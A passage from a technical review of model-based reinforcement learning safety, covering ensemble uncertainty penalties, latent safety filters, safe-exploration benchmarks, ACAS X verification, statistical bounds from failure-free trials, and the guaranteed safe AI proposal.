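A variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends an imagined trajectory when it enters a flagged region and shows that this is equivalent to a halt state with zero reward. This deters a planner from entering the region only if continuing elsewhere would earn a positive return. When every step is penalized, for example for energy use, halting early can yield a higher return than continuing.

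### How well the penalties follow model error

Lu and colleagues compared the penalties in use with the actual error of one-step predictions. They trained ensembles on recordings of two simulated robots, the running HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They first tested the ensembles on recordings from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose return the model overestimated most, and had them generate trajectories in the model. They then loaded each predicted state into the simulator to see what the same action would actually have done.

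The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a penalty puts the predictions in exactly the order of their true errors and about 0 if it is uninformative.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of average variance plus disagreement | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
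| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The standard way of combining both kinds of uncertainty did slightly better than the specialized penalties. MOPO's heuristic did surprisingly well for a measure of noise, probably because these simulators have no noise, so a network that predicts a wide spread has usually failed to fit the data. For a drone flying in wind, the predicted spread would partly reflect the wind rather than model error.

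On HalfCheetah, all three useful penalties lost about 0.2 when the trajectories came from exploiting policies. Warning signals that worked on recordings also did far worse on plans chosen by CEM, as the previous section described. Lu and colleagues conclude that offline methods still need better detectors for the errors that arise in them. They also found that the penalties follow model error more closely than distance from the data, so an ensemble can be confident far from any recording. Such confidence is reasonable where the networks generalize well, but it means a low penalty doesn't show that a state is familiar.

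The scale of the uncertainty estimates matters as well as their ranking. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) proposes correcting the scale by comparing the model's stated probabilities with observed frequencies on held-out transitions and learning a map from one to the other. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the actual next state only 70% of the time, and its 98% intervals contain it 90% of the time. After recalibration, the planner uses the original 98% interval as its 90% interval.

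Recalibration corrects a model's prediction intervals only on average over the held-out data. Suppose 5% of a drone's recorded transitions are close to a wall. If the 90% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time in open air and never near the wall, they contain it about 90% of the time overall, and the model passes the check. A planner that often flies the drone near walls will then often rely on intervals that are wrong.

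### Failures with a perfect model

MOPO, MOReL and their successors scored well on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks with simulated robots. Researchers took this as evidence that the penalties prevent policies from exploiting model errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator. With no model error left, performance should have improved or stayed the same.

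It collapsed on most tasks. The table shows the scores with the learned model and the true model, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Source of recordings | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 75 → 72 | 107 → 17 | 88 → 7 |
| Mixed policies | 72 → 72 | 104 → 72 | 90 → 8 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 108 → 85 | 113 → 6 | 115 → 8 |

Sims and colleagues ran one procedure with the true model and treated the result as evidence against all methods that use uncertainty penalties, because every such penalty becomes zero when there is no uncertainty. Their claim that existing methods completely fail is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed.

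They trace the collapse to the short imagined trajectories inherited from MBPO. Suppose the recordings cover positions from 0 to 10 metres, a robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and each imagined trajectory has five steps. The robot can then reach positions beyond 14 metres only on the fifth step. Training updates the critic's estimate for a state when the robot takes an action there, using the estimated value of the next state. A position of 14.5 metres is only ever a next state, so its estimated value influences other estimates but is never corrected. If that estimate is too high, training passes the error back to nearby positions, and the policy learns to head for the farthest positions it can reach.

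Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states. They reproduced the problem in a two-dimensional world with exact transitions, where the policy ignored the reward and moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Inserting the correct values at these states, which made up 0.4% of those visited, solved the problem completely.

The same thing seems to happen on the benchmark when the model is learned and there is no penalty. Estimated values grew beyond 10 billion. Values that large would require predicted rewards of around 100 million per step, but the model predicted between 2 and 5, about the same as the simulator. The penalties help because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty is also high. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and a direct measure of uncertainty about the values was between 0.27 and 0.49.

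Sims and colleagues propose training an ensemble of critics instead and using the lowest of their estimates. With the true model, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine tasks. They acknowledge that the models for these benchmarks are highly accurate over short predictions, and that their method may also need an uncertainty penalty where model error is a real problem.

The diagnosis doesn't apply to a planner like PETS, which runs a new search for each decision and has no critic. But it weakens the evidence from benchmark scores, because a penalty can raise the return a great deal without preventing any exploitation of model errors.

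### Imagined states that become familiar again

The ensembles in those tests predict physical states. Berger and colleagues examined whether disagreement works equally well in Dreamer's latent model. They trained two versions of the model on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state from the current one. They also trained a decoder to recover the robot's physical state from the latent state, so they could compare imagined movements with real ones.

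For each training run, they selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar cases and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. From each state, they used the model to predict ten 50-step trajectories, then executed the same actions in the simulator. Each point on their curves averages 500 trajectories. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual body positions.

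From familiar starts, the error grew over the 50 steps while ensemble disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level of the familiar cases, even though the imagined body was still far from the real one. When the model received a new camera image at every step, the error from unfamiliar starts fell too, so the error comes from predicting without observations.

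Berger and colleagues explain this as an attraction towards latent states that are common in the training data. Suppose a robot starts to slip on a wet floor, which rarely happens in its training data. The first imagined states are unusual, and the networks disagree. Within a few steps, the model predicts ordinary walking on a dry floor, and the disagreement falls because all five networks can predict the next step. The disagreement measures how hard it is to predict onwards from an imagined state, but not whether the robot would really be in that state.

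The familiar states also tend to be ones in which a well-trained robot is performing well. Over 5,000 imagined trajectories per task and model, the predicted rewards were systematically higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator. A policy trained on such predictions learns to act as if bad states usually improve on their own.

An ensemble for physical states behaved differently. From an unfamiliar start on HalfCheetah, its predictions became unstable and the disagreement stayed high, which made the error visible. That comparison rests on plots of individual trajectories, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation, not a definitive finding. Some of the measured error may also come from the decoder, which recovers physical states imperfectly. Dreamer imagines only 16 steps, so errors have less time to grow than in these tests. But the disagreement dropped early,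 so it fails to warn of errors even over a shorter horizon.

Using ensemble disagreement can still improve the average performance of a Dreamer agent. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues rewarded an agent for exploring where its networks disagreed and excluded the most doubtful imagined trajectories from policy training. Their filter flags a state if its disagreement is unusually high for that step of the prediction, and discards a trajectory if too many of its states are flagged. In a driving simulator, the reward rose from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. The measure of crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but it hardly changed per metre driven, so the agent drove further without driving more safely.

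### A penalty that led to more collisions

In the workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) reports that penalizing disagreement among an ensemble of three networks made a simulated robot crash more often. The robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it senses with a 32-beam laser scanner that has a range of 5 metres. The planner samples 50 action sequences, predicts ten steps ahead and chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost is the distance to the goal, plus a small penalty for large actions, plus a weighted risk signal, which in this experiment is the ensemble's disagreement.

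| Weight of risk signal | Disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The figures are the shares of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Wang explains the rise by comparing disagreement with the true distance to obstacles at about 50,000 states. Overall the correlation between disagreement and closeness was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the scanner has picked up the obstacle. The networks disagree more in open areas with little data, so the penalty can push the robot out of harmless open space and into narrow gaps.

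The rise is less certain than the explanation suggests. Wang reports no significance test for it, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, 52 versus 68 collisions, in about 8% of comparisons between two independent sets of 200 episodes. Wang used the same obstacle layouts for every signal, so a paired test could give a clearer answer. The 26% baseline also matches none of the collision rates in Wang's separate comparison of four models, which ranged from 12% to 38%. The correlation of 0.11 at individual states is weak but positive, so Wang's description of disagreement as anti-correlated with safety fits the collision rates better than it fits those measurements.

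A larger limitation is that the cost had no term for collisions apart from the risk signal. With that signal's weight at zero, the planner simply headed for the goal. The experiment therefore shows only that disagreement can't replace a collision penalty. MOPO and MOReL use uncertainty in addition to the task's reward, and a planner that already avoids predicted collisions might still benefit from a warning that its predictions may be wrong.

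The two distance-based signals had a further advantage because they used the obstacles' observed positions instead of the model's predictions of them. The learned predictor is a fairer comparison. It is a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded state-action pairs, labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. It needs a record of past collisions, which is much easier to collect in a simulator than on a road. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change of action can turn a safe path into a crash, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere.

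### When agreement is misleading

Networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction because they share a bias. They usually have the same design, inputs and training data, so a fault in the data affects them all. Adding networks makes the average prediction more stable but does not correct the shared bias. The wrong position labels in the Wall task were such a fault, and penalizing disagreement between networks there helped less than checking actions against predicted movements.

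The world can also change after training. If someone mops the floor beside the ledge, the robot's position, speed and planned action are still the same as in thousands of recorded steps, so every network confidently predicts a dry-floor outcome. No measure computed from these inputs alone can detect the change. The robot has to compare its predictions with what happens next, which works if it loses grip gradually but is too late if the first slip makes it fall.

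Disagreement may also concern things unrelated to safety. The networks' predictions may differ on how leaves will move outside a window but all show the robot about to hit a glass door. These predictions can be perfectly accurate, and the low disagreement near the door is correct. The mistake is to treat confidence about what will happen as confidence that nothing bad will happen. Penalizing predicted collisions would help, but more data or a better ensemble would not.

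### What ensembles can do

The case for ensembles is strongest for models with a few physical state variables. In such models, disagreement between the networks has a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the true error, which helps a designer find gaps in the data, and measuring it requires only a few extra networks. Methods with uncertainty penalties also learn good policies from poor recordings. In the comparison by Sims and colleagues, on recordings from mixed policies, MOPO scored 72 on HalfCheetah, 104 on Hopper and 86 on Walker2d, while imitating the recorded actions scored 38, 17 and 20. Part of this improvement may come from protection against edge-of-reach states.

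Tuning also affects performance. Lu and colleagues improved on an earlier, carefully tuned method by 43% using a single setting for all tasks. Contrary to the usual advice, they found that longer imagined trajectories typically gave better results when combined with larger penalties.

Other methods use disagreement to decide how far to trust a prediction, without changing the reward. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues let an imagined trajectory continue only while the networks' predictions are similar enough. A limit on each step can miss errors that build up, since 50 steps that each pass the test may together lead far from what would really happen. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also by Frauenknecht and colleagues, therefore tracks the error accumulated along the trajectory and stops when the total gets too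 large. It also separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data, so a trajectory through gusty conditions can continue if the training data cover them well.

In a latent model like Dreamer's, a running total of disagreement would preserve the high early values that Berger and colleagues measured from unfamiliar starts. The total would remain small from familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix this and that the latent model itself has to change.

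A Bayesian planner treats the networks as a sample of the models that fit the data and looks for the policy with the best average return across them, with no added pessimism, much as PETS does for action sequences. A policy that remembers earlier steps can also learn which network is right. For example, the machine might take a cautious first step, measure how slippery the floor is and choose the rest of the route accordingly. This avoids the excessive caution of a fixed penalty and suits tasks where the machine can recover from a mistake.

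Averaging gives no protection against a danger that none of the networks predicts, and it can fail even when one of them does predict the danger. Suppose the reward for completing the route is 20 instead of 1, and one network in five still predicts a fall, which has a reward of −50. The average is now 6, so the robot sets out. Under MOReL's rule, the disagreement would have stopped the robot if the threshold was low enough.

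## Trials in safety benchmarks, on robots and in aircraft

Complete systems combine a world model with a planner, a cost limit or a safety filter, and researchers test them by counting how often something goes wrong. These trials need no assumption about the model's accuracy, but they cover only the situations tested and provide little evidence about failures too rare to have occurred.

### Agents trained under a cost limit

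Safety-Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching the hazards around it. Violations add to the episode's cost, and the agent must keep the expected cost within a limit, often 25 per episode. If every step in contact with a hazard adds 1, an agent can touch hazards for 25 steps of each episode and still meet the limit.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns these tasks from small first-person camera images. Its latent world model has the same basic design as Dreamer's. LAMBDA fits a bell curve to the weights that one network passes through during training and draws several versions of the network from it, which takes less memory than training an ensemble. It predicts a policy's return and cost under each version, then uses the highest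 return to encourage exploration and the highest cost to make the agent cautious.

Training subtracts the predicted cost, multiplied by a weight, from the predicted return. The weight rises while the predicted cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. The method assumes that the true model is among those the program could draw. Even then, a small sample can miss a danger. If one in ten of the models predicts a crash, a random sample of five will include none of them 59% of the time.

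According to As and colleagues, LAMBDA satisfied the constraints on all six tasks of the benchmark's standard set. LAMBDA learns partly from accidents simulated by its world model, so it needs fewer real ones, but nothing in the method protects the robot before the model is accurate.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds a constrained version of CEM to Dreamer. This planner favours action sequences whose predicted cost is below a fixed threshold. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found such thresholds hard to set. Their agent hardly explored under a strict threshold, and violations rose steeply under a looser one. Their own agent, SPOWL, instead uses the average predicted cost of its current policy as the threshold. It plans three steps ahead and carries out the plan only if its critics predict that the plan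 will earn at least as much reward as the policy's own action and incur no more cost.

SPOWL was compared with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, an agent that ignores costs, on an updated version of Safety-Gym. The last column shows the average cost per step multiplied by the five million steps of training.

| Task | Agent | Reward | Cost per episode after training | Total cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
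| Simple robot, easier goal task | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 258,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 67,000 |
| Simple robot, harder goal task | TD-MPC2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 821,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 111,000 |
| | SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 140,000 |
| Four-legged "ant", easier goal task | TD-MPC2 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 341,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0.2 | 0 | 109,000 |
| | SPOWL | 38.9 | 2.0 | 138,000 |

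On the easier task, SPOWL accumulated about as much safety cost during training as the finished agent would in 44,000 episodes. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training, before good policies emerge. A final cost of zero can also be misleading. SafeDreamer's ant reached zero cost but earned almost no reward, so it avoided hazards without learning the task.

The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer because a rival group ran it. SafeDreamer also had trouble collecting data on the ant task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps.

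### A theorem about safe exploration and its neural version

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can stay within its cost limit while it is still learning. The algorithm starts from policies the designer knows are safe and uses a Gaussian process to put a confidence band around the machine's motion. For each safe policy, it computes the highest expected cost under any model in the band. It admits a new policy if this cost, plus an allowance for how much the new policy differs from the safe one, is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 15, and the allowance is 8. The total is 23, so the algorithm admits the new policy.

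The agent then explores where its model is most uncertain, using only policies from the safe set. New data narrows the band, which lowers the worst-case costs and adds policies to the safe set. The expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with a probability that the designer chooses. The theorem also gives a number of episodes after which the agent does nearly as well as the best policy it could safely reach. That number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

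As and colleagues say that the exact algorithm is difficult to implement when states and actions are continuous. For a simulated pendulum with a speed limit, they kept the Gaussian process but replaced the worst case over all models with the highest cost among sampled trajectories. This version never exceeded the limit in ten episodes of exploration, but a version that used only the mean prediction did.

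For tasks with camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent world models. Little of what the theorem requires remains:

| The theorem requires | The neural version has |
|---|---|
| At least one policy known to be safe | 200,000 initial steps in which violations carry no direct penalty |
| A band that contains the true motion, based on a bound on its RKHS norm | The spread among the ensemble's predictions |
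| The highest expected cost under any model in the band | The average predicted cost plus λ times the disagreement, with λ set by tuning |
| A Lipschitz cost | A cost that can jump from 0 to 1 on contact |
| Direct observation of the physical state | Camera images |
| Continuous policies | Policy networks, which are continuous |

Like MOPO's penalty, the one in the third row is cautious enough only if it covers the model's actual error. Even so, after the initial steps, which made up less than 5% of the data, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than LAMBDA and the other agents on all the standard tasks tested, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three harder tasks, where the robot got no reward until it reached its goal, ActSafe broke the constraint only once.

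### A filter that measures its model's mistakes

A robot can also use a latent safety filter. Because the filter learns from imagined trajectories, an optimistic world model can make it overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, which treats any latent state with high ensemble disagreement as a failure. The backup policy then learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known dangers, much as MOReL's halt state deters a planner from entering unknown regions.

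Cao and Bansal propose measuring the model's mistakes directly. Their filter repeats these steps while the robot operates:

1. Encode the new camera image and measure the distance between the resulting latent state and the one that the model had predicted.
2. Add this error to a list of recent errors and use the list to set a radius.
3. Predict the next latent state for the action that the robot proposes.
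4. Search within the radius around this prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below a threshold, hand control to the backup policy.

The radius grows when predictions fail and shrinks when they succeed, so the filter becomes cautious only when it has a reason to.

The first test used a simulated car that steers around an obstacle. The world model learned from 1,500 trajectories on a normal surface, but in the test a slippery zone made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Maps of the score over many positions and headings showed no visible difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the area. This failure is expected when the world changes after training, because all the networks had learned the same normal surface.

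Another filter, ACoFi, compares its estimate of safety with a second estimate computed from the same world model. In the slippery zone, its warning signal stayed at zero for several steps because both estimates were wrong in the same way. The prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered away in time. This worked because the car slipped before it reached the obstacle. The filter gets no warning if the first large prediction error is the accident itself.

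### What the coverage theorem bounds

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. Cao and Bansal set a target miss rate of 20%, where a miss is a step whose error is larger than the radius. The program keeps a working miss rate, which starts at 20%, and sets the radius so that roughly this share of past errors is larger. After each miss, the program lowers the working rate by 0.04, which enlarges the radius. After each step without a miss, it raises the rate by 0.01. One miss offsets four steps without a miss, so the long-run share of misses settles at 20%.

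This works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. If the working rate falls to zero, the radius becomes infinite and misses stop. If the rate rises to one, every step counts as a miss and the rate comes down again. The working rate therefore stays within a limited distance of its starting value, and with these settings the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T.

An infinite radius would be useless, because the search would find a disaster somewhere in the latent space before every action. Cao and Bansal therefore use held-out recordings to cap the radius. In the simulated arm tests described below, the cap is high enough that, with 95% probability, a new comparable trajectory exceeds it in at most 10% of its steps. Their theorem combines the two guarantees to show that, with at least 95% probability, the error exceeds the capped radius in at most 20% + 10%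 + 17/T of the steps.

On the real robot, they calibrated the cap with only 30 recordings and used looser settings. With these settings, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. The robot makes 15 decisions per second, so a ten-second run has 150 steps and the limit is 56%. The theorem thus allows the error to exceed the radius in more than half of the steps, possibly including those just before an accident.

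The theorem also does not limit errors in the safety value function or the backup policy. It assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which Cao and Bansal acknowledge can fail when the filter changes what the robot does. They describe the method as reactive and state that it provides no formal safety guarantees.

Other latent filters also use a quantity that differs from the one calibrated. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user show the robot a picture of what to avoid. They calibrate a threshold for how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure, then apply the same threshold to the learned value function, assuming that its errors are small.

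### Vases and tomatoes

Cao and Bansal next had a simulated robot arm put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. When the model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the alternatives.

They then disturbed the model by delaying its camera images or changing the length of its time steps. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying states as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, and fewer failures than ACoFi and the basic latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues. But it left more tasks unfinished than it had without the disturbances, partly because the arm's ordinary policy had never learned to resume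 after an interruption.

The networks therefore disagreed too little to protect the car and too much for the arm to work, and a single threshold has to handle both kinds of error. Cao and Bansal suggest that the networks disagree more often on the arm because it has many possible contacts and movements.

Whether UNISafe did better or worse under these disturbances depends on how bad each outcome is. A stalled arm leaves the vase intact and can try again, so a designer who cares only about breakage would choose UNISafe. Stalling would be more dangerous for a robot on a motorway.

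In the hardware trial, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions and replayed all 120 under each of four filters, making 480 runs. They counted how many failed throws each filter rescued and how many successful ones it preserved.

- Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of throws.
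- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the basic filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter both rescued many.
- When the world model received images ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the new filter still rescued a significant number. The best of the others rescued half as many.

In the last condition, the old images still looked familiar, so the predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed. UNISafe had stalled in simulation but did not stall in this test, which was easier in that respect because the replayed actions did not depend on where earlier interventions had left the arm. A policy that reacts to its surroundings can drift into ever less familiar states.

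Each comparison uses 20 throws per filter. If a filter rescues 10 of 20, its true rescue rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so only large differences between filters are informative. The new filter needs about 40 milliseconds of computation per decision, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds available.

### Training against a learned adversary

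A filter can also be trained for bad outcomes before any error has appeared. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train a second network, the adversary, to alter the world model's predictions so that the robot is in as much danger as possible. The value function and the backup policy learn to handle these altered predictions. This restores the worst-case disturbance of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which the basic latent filter had replaced with an average.

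Seo and Bajcsy place two limits on the adversary, because a latent state has no wind speed that an engineer could cap as in a physical model. The adversary's altered prediction must stay within a set distance of the original, measured between the two probability distributions, and it must lead to latent states that resemble the training data. They set both limits by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories.

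The method, called LUCID, was tested on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. The car's true equations were known, which made it possible to compute which states are really unsafe. In closed-loop tests, the basic filter failed in 11.4% of runs and LUCID in 3.8%. With random sideways and forward drift instead of reversed steering, the basic filter failed in 21.8% and LUCID in 2.1%. A simpler form of caution, taking the worst of ten sampled predictions, failed in 6.1% of runs with reversed steering and 3.4% with drift.

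The results depended heavily on the limits on the adversary. In the drift test, LUCID wrongly classified 2% of safe states as unsafe and missed 7% of unsafe ones. When the adversary could move twice as far from the original prediction, the false alarm rate rose to 73%. When it could move only half as far, LUCID missed 27% of unsafe states. Without the requirement to resemble the training data, the false alarm rate reached 76%, because the adversary found impossible disasters that the model wrongly rated as likely. This is the reverse of model exploitation, because the adversary searches for errors that make a plan look worse than it is.

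In a simulated task, an arm had to slide one block onto another while the blocks' weight and friction varied. Without a filter, one of the tested policies failed in 54% of runs. The basic filter did not reduce the failure rate, while LUCID lowered it to 19% and raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. When weight and friction were fixed, 18% of runs failed with LUCID, compared with 39% with the basic filter. The remaining uncertainty in that setting came from what the cameras couldn't show and from the model's errors.

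Seo and Bajcsy used a real robot arm that serves fried eggs from a spatula, and varied the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. They replayed 50 recorded attempts on each of three surfaces and report that LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, a policy proposed eight sequences of actions and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome under the adversary. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with this selection, compared with 7 of 20 without it. If selection made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

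Seo and Bajcsy did not compare LUCID with the filter of Cao and Bansal, and the two address different problems. LUCID can prepare before the first action for variation that the training data contains, such as an oily spatula. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the adversary can't produce outcomes that the world model has never learned to represent. If a slippery zone were missing from the data, for example, LUCID couldn't prepare for it, but Cao and Bansal's filter could at least react to the prediction errors.

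### ACAS X

ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, uses a small transition model that engineers wrote themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS II, the system long used on airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Standards bodies published the specification for the airliner version in 2018.

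Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos described the design in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). A state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and the current advice. The model treats changes in vertical speed as random and allows for the pilot's delay in responding. A near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty, while alerts and changes of advice carry small ones.

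A program divides the states into a grid and works backwards from the moment of closest approach, storing the expected penalty for each piece of advice in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state about once a second and looks up the advice with the lowest expected penalty. The penalties balance safety against unnecessary alerts. If a near collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01, the system alerts only when doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The table is the best one for the assumed model and penalties, up to the accuracy of the grid, but following its advice does not rule out a collision.

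In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore examined the advice using a simpler model without probabilities. In this model, the two aircraft approach in a straight line at constant speed, the pilot who receives the advice follows it with at least a certain acceleration, and the other aircraft does not change its vertical speed. For each piece of advice, they worked out the starting positions from which it prevents a near collision, and verified the result with theorem-proving software.

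They then compared these safe regions with an actual version of the table and found conflicts, including encounters in which a pilot could follow the advice and still come too close to the other aircraft. A conflict is not always a fault, because the system can correct its advice a few seconds later. The same group therefore later determined when a change of advice could still prevent a collision. In 2017, Kouskoulas and colleagues extended the proofs to aircraft that accelerate vertically.

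The proofs hold only under their assumptions about how the aircraft and the pilot behave. Engineers also tested the system in very large numbers of simulated encounters, generated by statistical models of air traffic based on radar recordings. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that searches for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision, which random simulation might take a very long time to produce. Flight tests, which began in 2013, covered far fewer encounters but used real aircraft and sensors.

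This combination is hard to reproduce for a latent world model. A table is practical for a handful of variables, but the latent states in Seo and Bajcsy's work have about a thousand. Jeannin and colleagues could also state their theorem in terms of altitude and speed, which are not separate variables in a latent state.

### How much a run without failures shows

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability equals 5%:

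p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 480 | 0.62% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Zero failures in 480 independent runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 throws a day would fail more than once a day on average. A single failure in the 480 runs would raise that limit to about 1%.

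The tomato trial supports a much weaker claim. Its 480 runs included failures and were divided among four filters, so each filter had 120 runs, with only 40 in each condition. The runs also weren't independent, because the trial used the same 120 recorded throws for every filter. Cao and Bansal designed the trial to compare filters, which takes far fewer runs than showing that failures are rare.

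The bound also applies only to the system and conditions in the trial. If the designer retrains the world model or changes the filter, earlier runs no longer count. Testing a failure rate of one in a million takes three million runs, which in practice requires a simulator. For aircraft, the resulting bound would cover only encounters like those the traffic model generates, however many runs are done.

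## Arguments for guaranteeing advanced AI through a world model

AI systems may soon do work for which nobody can list all the situations to test, such as running a laboratory or writing the software for a power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't show that such systems are safe, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions change after the tests. It proposes using a world model to help prove safety. Critics reply that nobody can build a good enough model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, are working on related ideas.

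### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs will affect its surroundings. Here the term includes models that people write by hand.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability that anyone gets hurt.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

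Without a world model, a verifier can check only the outputs themselves. It could confirm that a laboratory robot's instructions include no forbidden chemical, but not that the mixture won't explode. A world model lets the verifier judge outputs by their predicted effects, even if they come from an opaque neural network. The world model therefore has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would rather it include too many possible effects than too few.

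They rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
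| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dreamer and DINO-WM are at level 1. At level 3, the model contains statements that an expert can read and dispute, such as "the seal breaks above 80 °C", unlike the weights of a neural network. Level 4 uses a sound abstraction, which is a simplified model that includes everything the laws of physics allow. A shield's abstraction must meet the same requirement. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as "the program never requests more than 5 volts". A single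 system can combine levels, for example by using a stronger model of its sensors than of the people around it.

A program of a few hundred lines can check a long machine-written proof, so people don't need to understand the proof themselves. They still need to trust the world model and the specification, because the proof assumes both are correct.

### Uncertainty about the model

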